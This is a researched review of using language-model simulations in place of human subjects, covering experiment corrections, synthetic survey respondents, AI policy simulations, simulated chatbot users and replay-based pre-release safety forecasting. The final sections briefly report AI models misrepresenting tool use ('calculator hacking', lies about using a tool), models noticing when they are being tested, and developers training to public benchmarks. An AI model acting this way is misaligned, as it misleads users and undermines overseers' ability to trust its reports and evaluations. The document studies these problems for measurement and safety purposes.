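Suppose a simulation of 100,000 users shows a rise of 5.0 points. A test on 2,000 of them finds a human effect of 0.6, and the simulated effect for those 2,000 is 5.2. The estimate is 5.0 + (0.6 − 5.2) = 0.4. The simulator's exaggeration cancels out, and the estimate is 0.2 points below the test result because the sample happened to contain people for whom the model predicts a slightly larger effect than usual.

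Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, show why the errors cancel on average however bad the model is. Experimenters know each person's chance of receiving the treatment, so they can weight the prediction errors in the sample to match the error in the simulated effect. This requires no assumption about surrogacy. They tested the method on a US trial that paid 1,000 adults $1,000 a month for three years, treating the outcomes of only a tenth of the participants as known. Across fourteen outcomes, it cut the variance of the estimates by 15.3 to 45.6 per cent compared with using that tenth alone. Achieving the same precision without the predictions would take 18 to 84 per cent more participants with known outcomes.

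An estimate with the full correction can be right on average and still be less precise than one without it. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that the full correction adds noise unless predictions and outcomes are fairly closely related. If both have the same spread, their correlation within each group has to exceed 0.5. In two survey experiments of 600 people each, the team gave GPT-5.4 a long profile of every participant, drawn from 500 earlier survey questions. The correlations were only about 0.13 and 0.37, and the full correction raised the variance by 36 and 8 per cent respectively.

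Arbour and colleagues recommend covariate adjustment instead. The analyst includes the model's prediction in an ordinary regression alongside the treatment, just as one might include a participant's age. The regression estimates how much weight to give the prediction, and a useless prediction gets almost none, so in large samples the result is never less precise than a plain comparison of the two groups. The variance falls by roughly the square of the correlation between the prediction and the outcome, which was a reduction of 2 and 14 per cent in these experiments.

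In the same surveys, the team used the model to predict each participant's unobserved response. With those predictions filled in, the estimated effect was −28 points where the plain comparison gave +4, and −20 where it gave +25.

Platforms have less to gain from covariate adjustment than survey researchers, because they already hold good predictors of behaviour. Arbour and colleagues analysed 5,000 users in an online platform's test of a new search ranking. The model's predictions cut the variance by 1.3 per cent, each user's past behaviour cut it by 15.5 per cent, and the two together cut it by 16.4 per cent. The method is more useful to outside researchers with small samples and no access to platform records. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, combined predictions from several models and reached the usual precision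 with up to 20 per cent fewer participants in samples of 75. In their larger samples, of up to 200 people, the variance was only 2 to 3 per cent lower than with ordinary adjustment.

Language models may add most when the background data include text, such as open-ended survey answers, because standard methods struggle to use it. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, designed an adjustment for this case. It uses only the part of a model's prediction that ordinary background data do not explain, and gives that part more weight for the kinds of people whose outcomes it predicts well.

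Comparing corrected results with the raw simulation can make the model look more useful than it is. In the foreign-policy experiments that Zhu and colleagues simulated, adding human data from a quarter of the participants roughly halved the raw model's typical error. But the average error was 0.086 with the same human data alone and 0.085 with the simulated answers added, and applying the full correction raised it to 0.100. When the human sample over-represented certain groups, adding the simulated answers brought the estimate closer to the truth in only 41 per cent of draws and increased the average error.

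None of these methods fixes a flawed human experiment. When network interference biases the human estimate, as in the Kuaishou sharing test, the adjustment makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

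## Opinion surveys: which people synthetic respondents misrepresent

The corrections that worked on headlines recover the average effect across all readers. A policy can help the average user and still harm a minority, so a simulated population also has to be accurate for each group. Opinion surveys are a good test of this because pollsters have large sets of human answers and know which groups the respondents belong to.

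Suppose a platform wants everyone who posts to prove their age with an identity document. A fifth of its users belong to a minority whose members often lack one. The platform polls two simulated populations.

| Support for the rule | Majority (80% of users) | Minority (20%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Simulation A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Simulation B | 75% | 0% | 60% |

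Both simulations match the total exactly. Simulation A hides the minority's opposition and Simulation B makes the minority unanimously opposed, but a company that compared only the totals with a human poll would accept either one. A simulation can also match the average treatment effect while getting the effect on each group wrong. If the rule adds one visit a week for each majority user and removes two for each minority user, the average change is a gain of 0.4 visits a week.

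### Pew's test of digital twins

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared synthetic respondents with high-quality polls of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports on digital twins, which are agents that each imitate one person. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are a large group, so a shortage of data about them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

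A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal. A model that gives each person the most common answer for their profile would produce both errors. If 60 per cent of one party and 45 per cent of the other support a rule, and every agent gives its own party's majority answer, simulated support becomes 100 and 0 per cent, and the gap grows from 15 points to 100. If the real figures are 60 and 55 per cent, every agent supports the rule and the gap disappears.

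Pew's work depends on interviewing people, so it is not a neutral judge of synthetic respondents. But academic researchers have found similar errors and measured them in more detail.

### How large the exaggeration is

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used two long-running surveys, the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. They gave four models short profiles of real respondents, with details such as age, sex and education, and had each model answer as each respondent would. Two of the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Meta's Llama.

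Their main measure is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

If two equal groups say yes at rates of 60 and 40 per cent, η² is 4 per cent. At 80 and 20 per cent it is 36 per cent, because η² grows with the square of the gap. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The real share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political categories, so anyone relying on the models would have greatly overestimated the political divide.

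Chen and colleagues also examined how a team would use such results to compare groups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the human gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. The most extreme group in the simulation was the wrong one in 50 per cent of the US cases and 72 per cent of the international ones. In one case, attitudes to government responsibility differed across education levels by less than 5 points among people and by 74 points in the simulation.

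Chance probably inflates the typical figures, because the simulated numbers come from about 100 respondents per question, while the human numbers come from the full surveys. If 100 agents fall into seven groups that do not differ, η² will still average about 6 per cent. The median excess in the US survey was 3 to 10 points, so part of it may be noise. Small samples also widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups, but noise cannot explain a 67 per cent share or a 74-point gap.

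The models predicted individuals' answers no better than a lookup table, which Chen and colleagues built from half of the human data and which returns the usual answer of people with a given profile. In the US survey, the table and the best model each matched 58.9 per cent of the answers, while logistic regression, a standard statistical model, matched 62.2 per cent. In the international survey, the table matched 38.8 per cent and the best model 27.7 per cent. The larger models were not reliably more faithful than the small ones. However, a lookup table needs human answers to the same question, so it can't predict answers to questions that nobody has yet put to people. Synthetic respondents would be most useful for those questions, but their errors would also be hardest to detect there.

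### Some studies find the opposite error

*Necessary for What?* (2026), which varied how much of a real person's record a model received, found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The synthetic answers preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin.

Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. The design consultancy put one open question to 604 tech and design professionals, and later to 120 synthetic respondents from a commercial platform. The question described a kind of work and asked which field it belonged to. About 70 per cent of the people used a term related to "UX" (user experience), against 84 per cent of the synthetic respondents, whose answers were much less varied. Both surveys led to the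 same overall conclusion, that UX remains the dominant name. The platform sometimes reworded the question, which may explain some of the difference.

The consultancy also compared job roles. According to Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, 93 per cent of the synthetic product managers used a UX term, against 44 per cent of the real ones. The real product managers were about 26 points below the overall human figure, while the synthetic ones were 9 points above the overall synthetic figure. The consultancy warned that synthetic data may understate differences between groups, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because the consultancy looked at what professionals call a field of work, while Chen and colleagues looked at how demographic groups differ in their attitudes.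 A model could pull every profession towards the most common label and still exaggerate political divisions. *Necessary for What?* is harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' result, because it also compares groups' attitudes and finds the synthetic respondents' gaps too small.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found both errors. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On specific questions, they erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services, and exaggerated others by education, sex and race. *Necessary for What?* found nearly the opposite, that differences in circumstances were the ones the models preserved. Across the ten surveys, using the survey's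 average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group.

The choice of personas can also distort differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), two sets of personas made countries look too similar and a third made them look too different. A company therefore cannot correct a synthetic poll by shrinking every gap by a fixed factor, because it does not know in advance which gaps are too wide and which too narrow.

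Ordinary accuracy scores can miss the loss of differences between countries. The same study blended real answers to the World Values Survey until only 3.7 per cent of the original divergence between countries remained. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of answers, the blended answers had only 6 per cent of a typical language model's error, so a test that relied on that measure would have ranked them far above any of the models.

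### Stereotypes, lost variety and thin data

Choosing the most common answer is only part of the cause. Chen and colleagues also had the models give a probability for each possible answer, which removes the need to choose one. In the US survey, this cut the divergence between Sonnet's overall distribution and the human one from 0.082 to 0.017. But the median excess in η² was 8 points with single answers and 10 with probabilities, so the model's estimates for each group were themselves stereotyped.

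*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested for stereotyping by changing only one demographic field in a profile. The models' answers changed with every field, even where people show no such effect. The prompt may encourage this, since listing six facts in a profile suggests that all six matter. The synthetic answers were also too consistent with one another and covered too narrow a range. The study also warns that if researchers publish synthetic answers as if people had given them, and the next models train on those answers, the human data will no longer be a clean standard for detecting these errors.

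The loss of variety among synthetic respondents matters for policy because unusual people often drive events. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), an interview podcast, the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli describes an "average persona effect", in which models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, even though outliers influence other people and shift political opinion. On a platform, the outliers include the accounts that post the most and the users who would organise a protest against a new rule.

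Small and disadvantaged groups also probably supply less of the text that models learn from. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared synthetic respondents with a national media survey and found an average error of 14 to 19 percentage points. With Google's Gemini, errors in the use of streaming, short videos and social networks grew from middle age upwards. Even without teenagers, whom the panel represented badly, the gap between the errors for the most overestimated and most underestimated groups was about 40 points with Gemini and 31 with the Korean model EXAONE. A regulator that used such a panel to estimate which age groups a rule on short videos would affect could easily get them wrong.

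Matching the agents to the census would not remove these errors. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that a panel with exactly the right mix of sex, age and region still gives biased estimates if the answers within each group differ from those of real people. The turnout simulation, which used census profiles, had this weakness.

### Copies of real people

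Defenders of the method reply that giving a model only a few demographic facts is a poor test, because it needs to know much more about each person. Their best-known evidence is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by the Stanford researcher Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer surveys as that person.

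People do not always agree with themselves, so Park and colleagues had the participants take the same survey again two weeks later and used their consistency as the ceiling:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own earlier answers

On the General Social Survey, the agents matched about 69 per cent of participants' answers, while the participants matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The agents' score of 0.85 is the ratio of these two rates, not the share of answers they matched. Agents given only demographic details scored 0.71, and using interviews also narrowed the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. The agents reproduced the results of five experiments, four of which had found an effect in the participants and one of which had not. This is encouraging for policy tests, although five experiments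 are very few.

Agents can match most people's answers without capturing how individuals differ. If 80 of 100 people support a rule and all 100 agents do, the agents are right 80 per cent of the time but identify none of the opponents. Correlating each person's answers with those of their digital twin, an agent built to imitate that person, reveals this failure. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the twins were slightly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a Science News article, describes a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they imitated.

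A policy test needs the right totals for the population and for each group, but it doesn't need every twin to match the person it is modeled on. Twins can miss even the population totals. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe four experiments by Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people. The twins got a few high-profile questions right but missed most of the others, and newer models and more data did not help.

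Interview transcripts do not settle the matter either. The survey platform Prolific polled, interviewed, and simulated 996 Americans, using personas that ranged from no information to full transcripts. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports the researchers' conclusion that the method suits exploratory work but should not replace measurement. Prolific's business is recruiting human participants, so it has the same commercial interest as Verasight. Still, the study varied the amount of information in the personas for the same set of people, which is the right way to test the proponents' claim.

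### What the firms claim

Vendors of synthetic panels publish much better figures. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* reports an average error of 3.3 points for twins built from the observed behaviour of real Americans. Training on behaviour is reasonable and worked well for Upworthy's headlines. But StatSocial advertises "probability-panel accuracy" while estimating that such panels, which recruit people at random, err by only 1 to 3 points. Its benchmarks are public results from organisations such as Pew, Gallup and the Census Bureau, so a language model may have been trained on some of the answers.

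In Verasight's tests, one system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. Pollsters ask about both constantly. On newer or less familiar questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. A question about a proposed platform rule is much more like the unfamiliar ones.

Election forecasts test models on results that cannot be in their training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares forecasts of the margin between the two parties in 14 races. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for averages of real ones. With only 14 races, the difference could be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that synthetic polls are better.

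A study by Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs reported that synthetic consumers reached about 90 per cent of human survey reliability across 57 surveys with 9,300 respondents. The surveys asked people whether they would buy a product, and the study did not check what they bought (Popular AI, 2026, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*).

### Gallup's conditions

The polling company Gallup is working with Simile, a firm founded by Stanford researchers behind the interview method. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, explain that about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews from autumn 2025. Each agent draws on one person's interview and survey answers, and the answers of a whole "agent bank" approximate those of a random sample. For the population as a whole, on questions close to the interview topics,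 the simulated answers were near enough to the human ones for Gallup to continue, but Marlar and Ritter give no error figures. Gallup describes its validation as independent, but it has a stake in the outcome because it is also developing new agent banks with Simile.

Gallup will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates or in place of people in its tracking research, and it promises never to present them as human answers. It will consider wider uses only if the responses are shown to be accurate and clearly suit the purpose, and if it is open about how it generated them. The next tests will measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the world changes after the interviews, and how accuracy varies across question formats. They will also check whether agents reproduce known patterns across demographic groups, and how much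 each extra piece of information about a person adds.

Most of the uses Gallup has in mind involve screening, such as refining questions before a real survey. It also hopes to model hard-to-reach populations, but the evidence is weakest for this use because models often represent these people worst. Without human data on them, nobody can check the results.

If a company can reach the groups, a modest human survey will catch the largest false differences in a simulation. With 100 people from each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about ±14 points, which is enough to reject a simulated gap of 74 points when the real one is under 5. Finding a real difference that the simulation missed takes a much larger sample, since reliably detecting a 10-point gap requires about 390 people from each group.

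## AI policy: simulated raters of regulation and simulated users of chatbots

Regulators can use surveys to measure support for a rule, but not to predict its effects. Those effects are especially hard to predict for AI, because few of the proposed rules have been in force anywhere for long. Researchers have started to use language models to compare possible rules before anyone adopts them. AI companies similarly want to know before release how a chatbot, or a rule about its behavior, will affect users. The evidence on simulated chatbot users is much stronger, because researchers can compare simulated conversations with real ones.

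### Searching two billion packages of rules

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) looks for packages of measures against three harms that generative AI could cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. In an earlier study, members of the public read short stories about each harm and proposed measures against it. Each measure specifies who should do what. One, for example, would have news publishers disclose any use of AI in their stories. There are 31 measures against political manipulation, and a package can include or omit each one, so there are 2³¹ possible packages, or just over 2 billion.

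Every package gets three scores. The four researchers estimated the cost of each measure from 1 to 3, and any one researcher could rule out a measure as legally or technically unworkable. Members of the public rated their agreement with each measure (1 to 7) and its priority (1 to 3), and the team multiplied the two averages to get a public support score.

Language models produce the score for harm reduction. A model rewrites three stories about the harm as if the package were in force. Each story is about 340 words long and set in the United States about five years in the future. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the team prompted to match the public's ratings, then scores the original and rewritten stories from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects.

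harm reduction = average over the stories of (0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in scale)

package score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The three scores have different units, so the team first expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average across 1,000 random packages.

Suppose package A is cheap and popular, with a harm reduction of 0.5, a cost of −1.0 and public support of 1.5. Package B is more ambitious, with a harm reduction of 1.5, a cost of 1.5 and public support of 0.2. With equal weights, A scores (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) ÷ 3 = 1.0 and B scores (1.5 − 1.5 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.07. If only harm reduction counts, B scores higher, at 1.5 to A's 0.5.

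Scoring all 2 billion packages would cost too much, so the team used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. For political manipulation, the algorithm starts by scoring about 200 random packages. It then pairs packages, favouring those with high scores, and usually swaps parts of their lists to make two new ones. Each measure has a 3 per cent chance of being added or removed, and the three best packages carry over unchanged. The cycle repeats until the best score stops improving. One search cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days. The search can settle on a package that scores better than similar ones but is not the best overall, and two-thirds of the packages it recommended were unique.

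The table shows how the choice of weights changed the recommended package, averaged over the three harms.

| What the weights favour | Measures chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Harm reduction (half), cost and support (a quarter each) | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Harm reduction and cost equally, support ignored | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
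| Harm reduction and support equally, cost ignored | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Support (half), harm reduction and cost (a quarter each) | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Cost (half), harm reduction and support (a quarter each) | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

With equal weights, the package against political manipulation contained only one measure, which required technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data. When only harm reduction counted, one package against sensationalism contained 12 of the 26 available measures, including four that the researchers considered unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

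The formula also favours short lists, because it adds up the costs of all the measures in a package but averages their public support. Every extra measure raises the cost, and any measure less popular than the average of those already chosen lowers the support. Only harm reduction favours a longer list. Barnett and colleagues averaged support on purpose, so that the search would not select everything. A regulator who added it up instead would get longer packages from the same ratings.

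### Milder stories

The harm score measures how much milder a model imitating lay raters rates a story. Barnett and colleagues stress that this is perceived, not actual, harm reduction, and they want policymakers to use the results as a starting point for further assessment. Even a tool used for this kind of screening has to rank policy measures better than chance, and the method gives little reason to think this one does.

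The main difficulty is that the model rewriting the story also determines whether the policy works. It can write that publishers comply with a disclosure rule and that voters read the disclosures, and nothing in the procedure checks either claim. One measure cut severity by 1.28 points and eleven cut it by 1.76, so a single measure achieved almost three-quarters of the larger reduction. Real policies can have diminishing returns too, but the model may also tend to write a happier story whenever it adds a policy, whatever the policy is. A placebo, such as a rule requiring publishers to change their typeface, would separate the two explanations. If it also cut severity by a point, most of the measured effect would come from the model's tendency to write happier stories.

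The team checked the rating model against 109 Americans' ratings of 18 stories. Its scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for scale. With so few stories, the 95 per cent interval on the severity correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. The check also covers ratings of single stories, whereas the search depends on the difference between two versions of the same story. Two Claude models gave lower ratings than o3-mini but similar differences between versions, which is some reassurance about the choice of model.

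The human ratings were themselves noisy. In an earlier and larger set of stories, each with six or seven raters, agreement was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test set has about 36 ratings per story, which makes the averages steadier. The team found no significant differences between demographic groups, but a sample of 109 people could detect only large ones.

### A simulated market for AI tests

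In Barnett and colleagues' stories, the rewriting model determines what publishers and technology companies do, whereas in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the organisations that a rule affects can react to it. Language models play six AI developers, a regulator and four types of funder, making monthly decisions about budgets, enforcement and investment over 40 rounds. Consumers and the news media follow fixed rules. In one run, a critical safety incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

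The study examines whether organisations that run benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) should keep the questions and scoring weights secret. Developers can train models to do well on a public test without making them more useful, and keeping the test private is a common remedy.

In the simulation, each developer's model has six numbers for its abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus some noise. Consumers' satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities, weighted by what they need, and not on the score itself. The outcome of interest is the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs the benchmark best matches.

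When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap can widen because the simulation assumes that a private test weights abilities slightly differently from the public one. Suppose developers have reached 0.8 in reasoning but only 0.5 in knowledge, because most benchmarks reward reasoning. Their model scores 0.605 on a public clinical test weighted 65 per cent towards knowledge and 35 per cent towards reasoning. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.65. The benefit to patients and doctors stays the same, so the gap widens.

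The team ran several checks on this result:

- Simple rules replaced the language models as decision-makers, and the direction of the change was the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- When the private tests used the same weights as the public ones, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in only 40 to 70 per cent of runs.
- Three runs each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 supported the main result, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

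These are good checks on whether the result follows from the model's assumptions, but they don't test the assumptions themselves. The researchers chose the weights for every benchmark by hand and acknowledge that the finding depends on the mix of tests and consumers they specified. When they counted only consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening.

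The language models also add little to the main finding. In the runs with simple rules, 93 to 96 per cent of the change came from rescoring the same abilities with different weights, which is arithmetic. The decision-makers matter mainly because their earlier investments determine which abilities are strong. The results are less stable on questions where the decision-makers matter more. In a small comparison, the effect on market concentration went in opposite directions depending on whether language models or simple rules ran the companies. The simulated developers estimate the hidden weights from their scores, but their prompts describe the benchmarks neutrally, in line with the PIMMUR checklist, so the study has not tested developers who are told to aim for those weights.

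The researchers present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and this hypothesis can be tested. An evaluator could randomly split the questions of a new benchmark, publish half and withhold the rest, then score the same models on both halves and ask users such as clinicians how useful they found each model. If the private half favoured models with strong reasoning and the clinicians did not, the simulation would have predicted a real effect. The researchers say the same software could also be used to study transparency mandates and audits, which a regulator would care about most, but they have not yet run those simulations.

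### How a simulated chatbot user works

Companies can test a chatbot on simulated users without modeling a whole market, by having one language model play the user while another is the product under test. *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives the simulated user a written task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, along with rules about how to behave. The agent can look up and change records in a database and must follow the company's policies. The two exchange messages until the simulated user judges that it has achieved its goal, and a program then checks whether the database is in the right state.

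A company can use the same set-up to compare usage rules, for example by letting the agent offer refunds in one version and not in the other. The comparison is informative only if the simulated customers react to the difference as real ones would.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by comparing 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent (GPT-5.2).

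| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

The simulated users were too helpful. They gave the agent all the details at once, where a person might say only that they need help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, while simulated users politely suggested something else. The agent failed in 22 per cent of tasks with the most helpful simulator and 36 per cent with people, so a company relying on that simulator would have expected about 40 per cent fewer failures than it got.

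Simulated users were also poor judges of the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent far more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The automatic database check was not a definitive measure of success either, since people considered 71 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

Four models trained specifically to imitate users were no closer to people overall than general-purpose ones, and more capable models were not reliably better. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a prompt to correct the differences they had found, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall match fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. People who repeated each other's tasks scored 92.7 on the same index.

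### Customers who never walk away

Zhou and colleagues' participants were paid to pretend to be customers, so they had no reason to give up. Real customers can lose interest, and *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines what simulators do at that point. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customer paid in 793 of them.

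At three points in each conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). If a real customer says they are busy and the simulated one asks about the price, the simulated message scores three steps too high.

Simulated messages were 0.09 steps too high on average for people who went on to buy and 0.40 too high for people who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of their messages, compared with 13.5 per cent for simulated ones, while the share who seemed to be weighing up a purchase was 21.9 per cent for real non-buyers and 40.1 per cent for simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth of its original size but hardly changed the difference between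 buyers and non-buyers. The simulated messages became less enthusiastic overall, including those for customers who really did buy. A second model family showed the same difference between the two groups.

This evidence comes from one company in one country, and a model did the scoring, but it suggests how simulated customers could mislead a company testing usage rules. Suppose the company is considering a rule that its sales agent must stop after two refusals in a row. If refusals were independent, two consecutive messages from a real non-buyer would both be refusals about 6 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for a simulated one. The rule would therefore seem to apply about a third as often as it really would. Simulated customers considered buying after 75 per cent of pitches and real ones after 45 per cent, so the simulation would also overstate how much a limit on pitches would hurt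 sales.

### Disagreement and disclosure

Chatbots that argue with users or flatter them raise a similar problem. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares users' replies in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, with what simulators wrote at the same points in the conversations. It measures how much more often real and simulated users object when the assistant challenges an opinion they have stated than when it endorses it.

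The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its behaviour much less than people did and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to human behaviour. The main simulator objected mostly when the assistant was factually wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Some agents in Proma and colleagues' belief experiment may have had the same weakness, since they seemed to rate statements by whether they were true. A prompt that limited what the simulator knew restored much of the human pattern, but showing it real examples did not.

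A company that wants its chatbot to contradict users who are wrong needs to know how many of them will be annoyed or leave. A simulated user who already knows the right answer will accept the correction gracefully, so the simulation will underestimate that number.

Simulated users also tend to reveal too much, which matters most for vulnerable people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. Professionals in those fields had written profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judging model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it.

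When the judge did not see the client's profile, it scored the answers about 5, which counts as safe. When it knew the client's situation, it scored the same answers 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable clients. Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the client to each question, choosing either those that professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set closed the gap. The scores are tentative because the team did not validate the judge against experts. Even so, a simulated user that puts its whole profile in the first message would get advice that real users in the same situation do not receive, so a test on such users would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

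### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a method for forecasting a new model's problems without simulating users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply, and have the new model write one instead. Automatic graders then measure the share of new replies that contain problems, such as banned sexual content or lies about using a tool, and that share is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so the company can measure the forecast's accuracy.

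OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 types of problem. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The replays predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time for problems whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only banned content, and on those problems it was right 54 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the replays. Models also seldom suspected that the replays were tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and nearly 100 per cent of conversations from traditional tests.

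This is the best forecasting record in the work on AI policy, but a simple baseline does almost as well. For GPT-5.4, the team committed in advance to comparing the replays with a forecast of no change from the previous model. The replays were closer on 11 of the 20 problems, and their average score was no better than the baseline's. They were closer on 8 of the 11 problems whose rates changed a lot, but on only 3 of the other 9. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't know in advance which problems' rates will change a lot, so it can't use the replays only where they work best.

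The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. The errors remained when they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own users, which rules out a change in what people were asking as the cause. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team says it has since fixed the main cause.

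Tasks in which a model uses many tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites have since changed and a faulty model could do real damage, so another language model imitates the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original records and code, a judging model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks by the company's own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

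Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time. A companion analysis by OpenAI found that 95 per cent of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish common problems from rare ones, but an auditor could not use them to enforce a limit on any particular problem.

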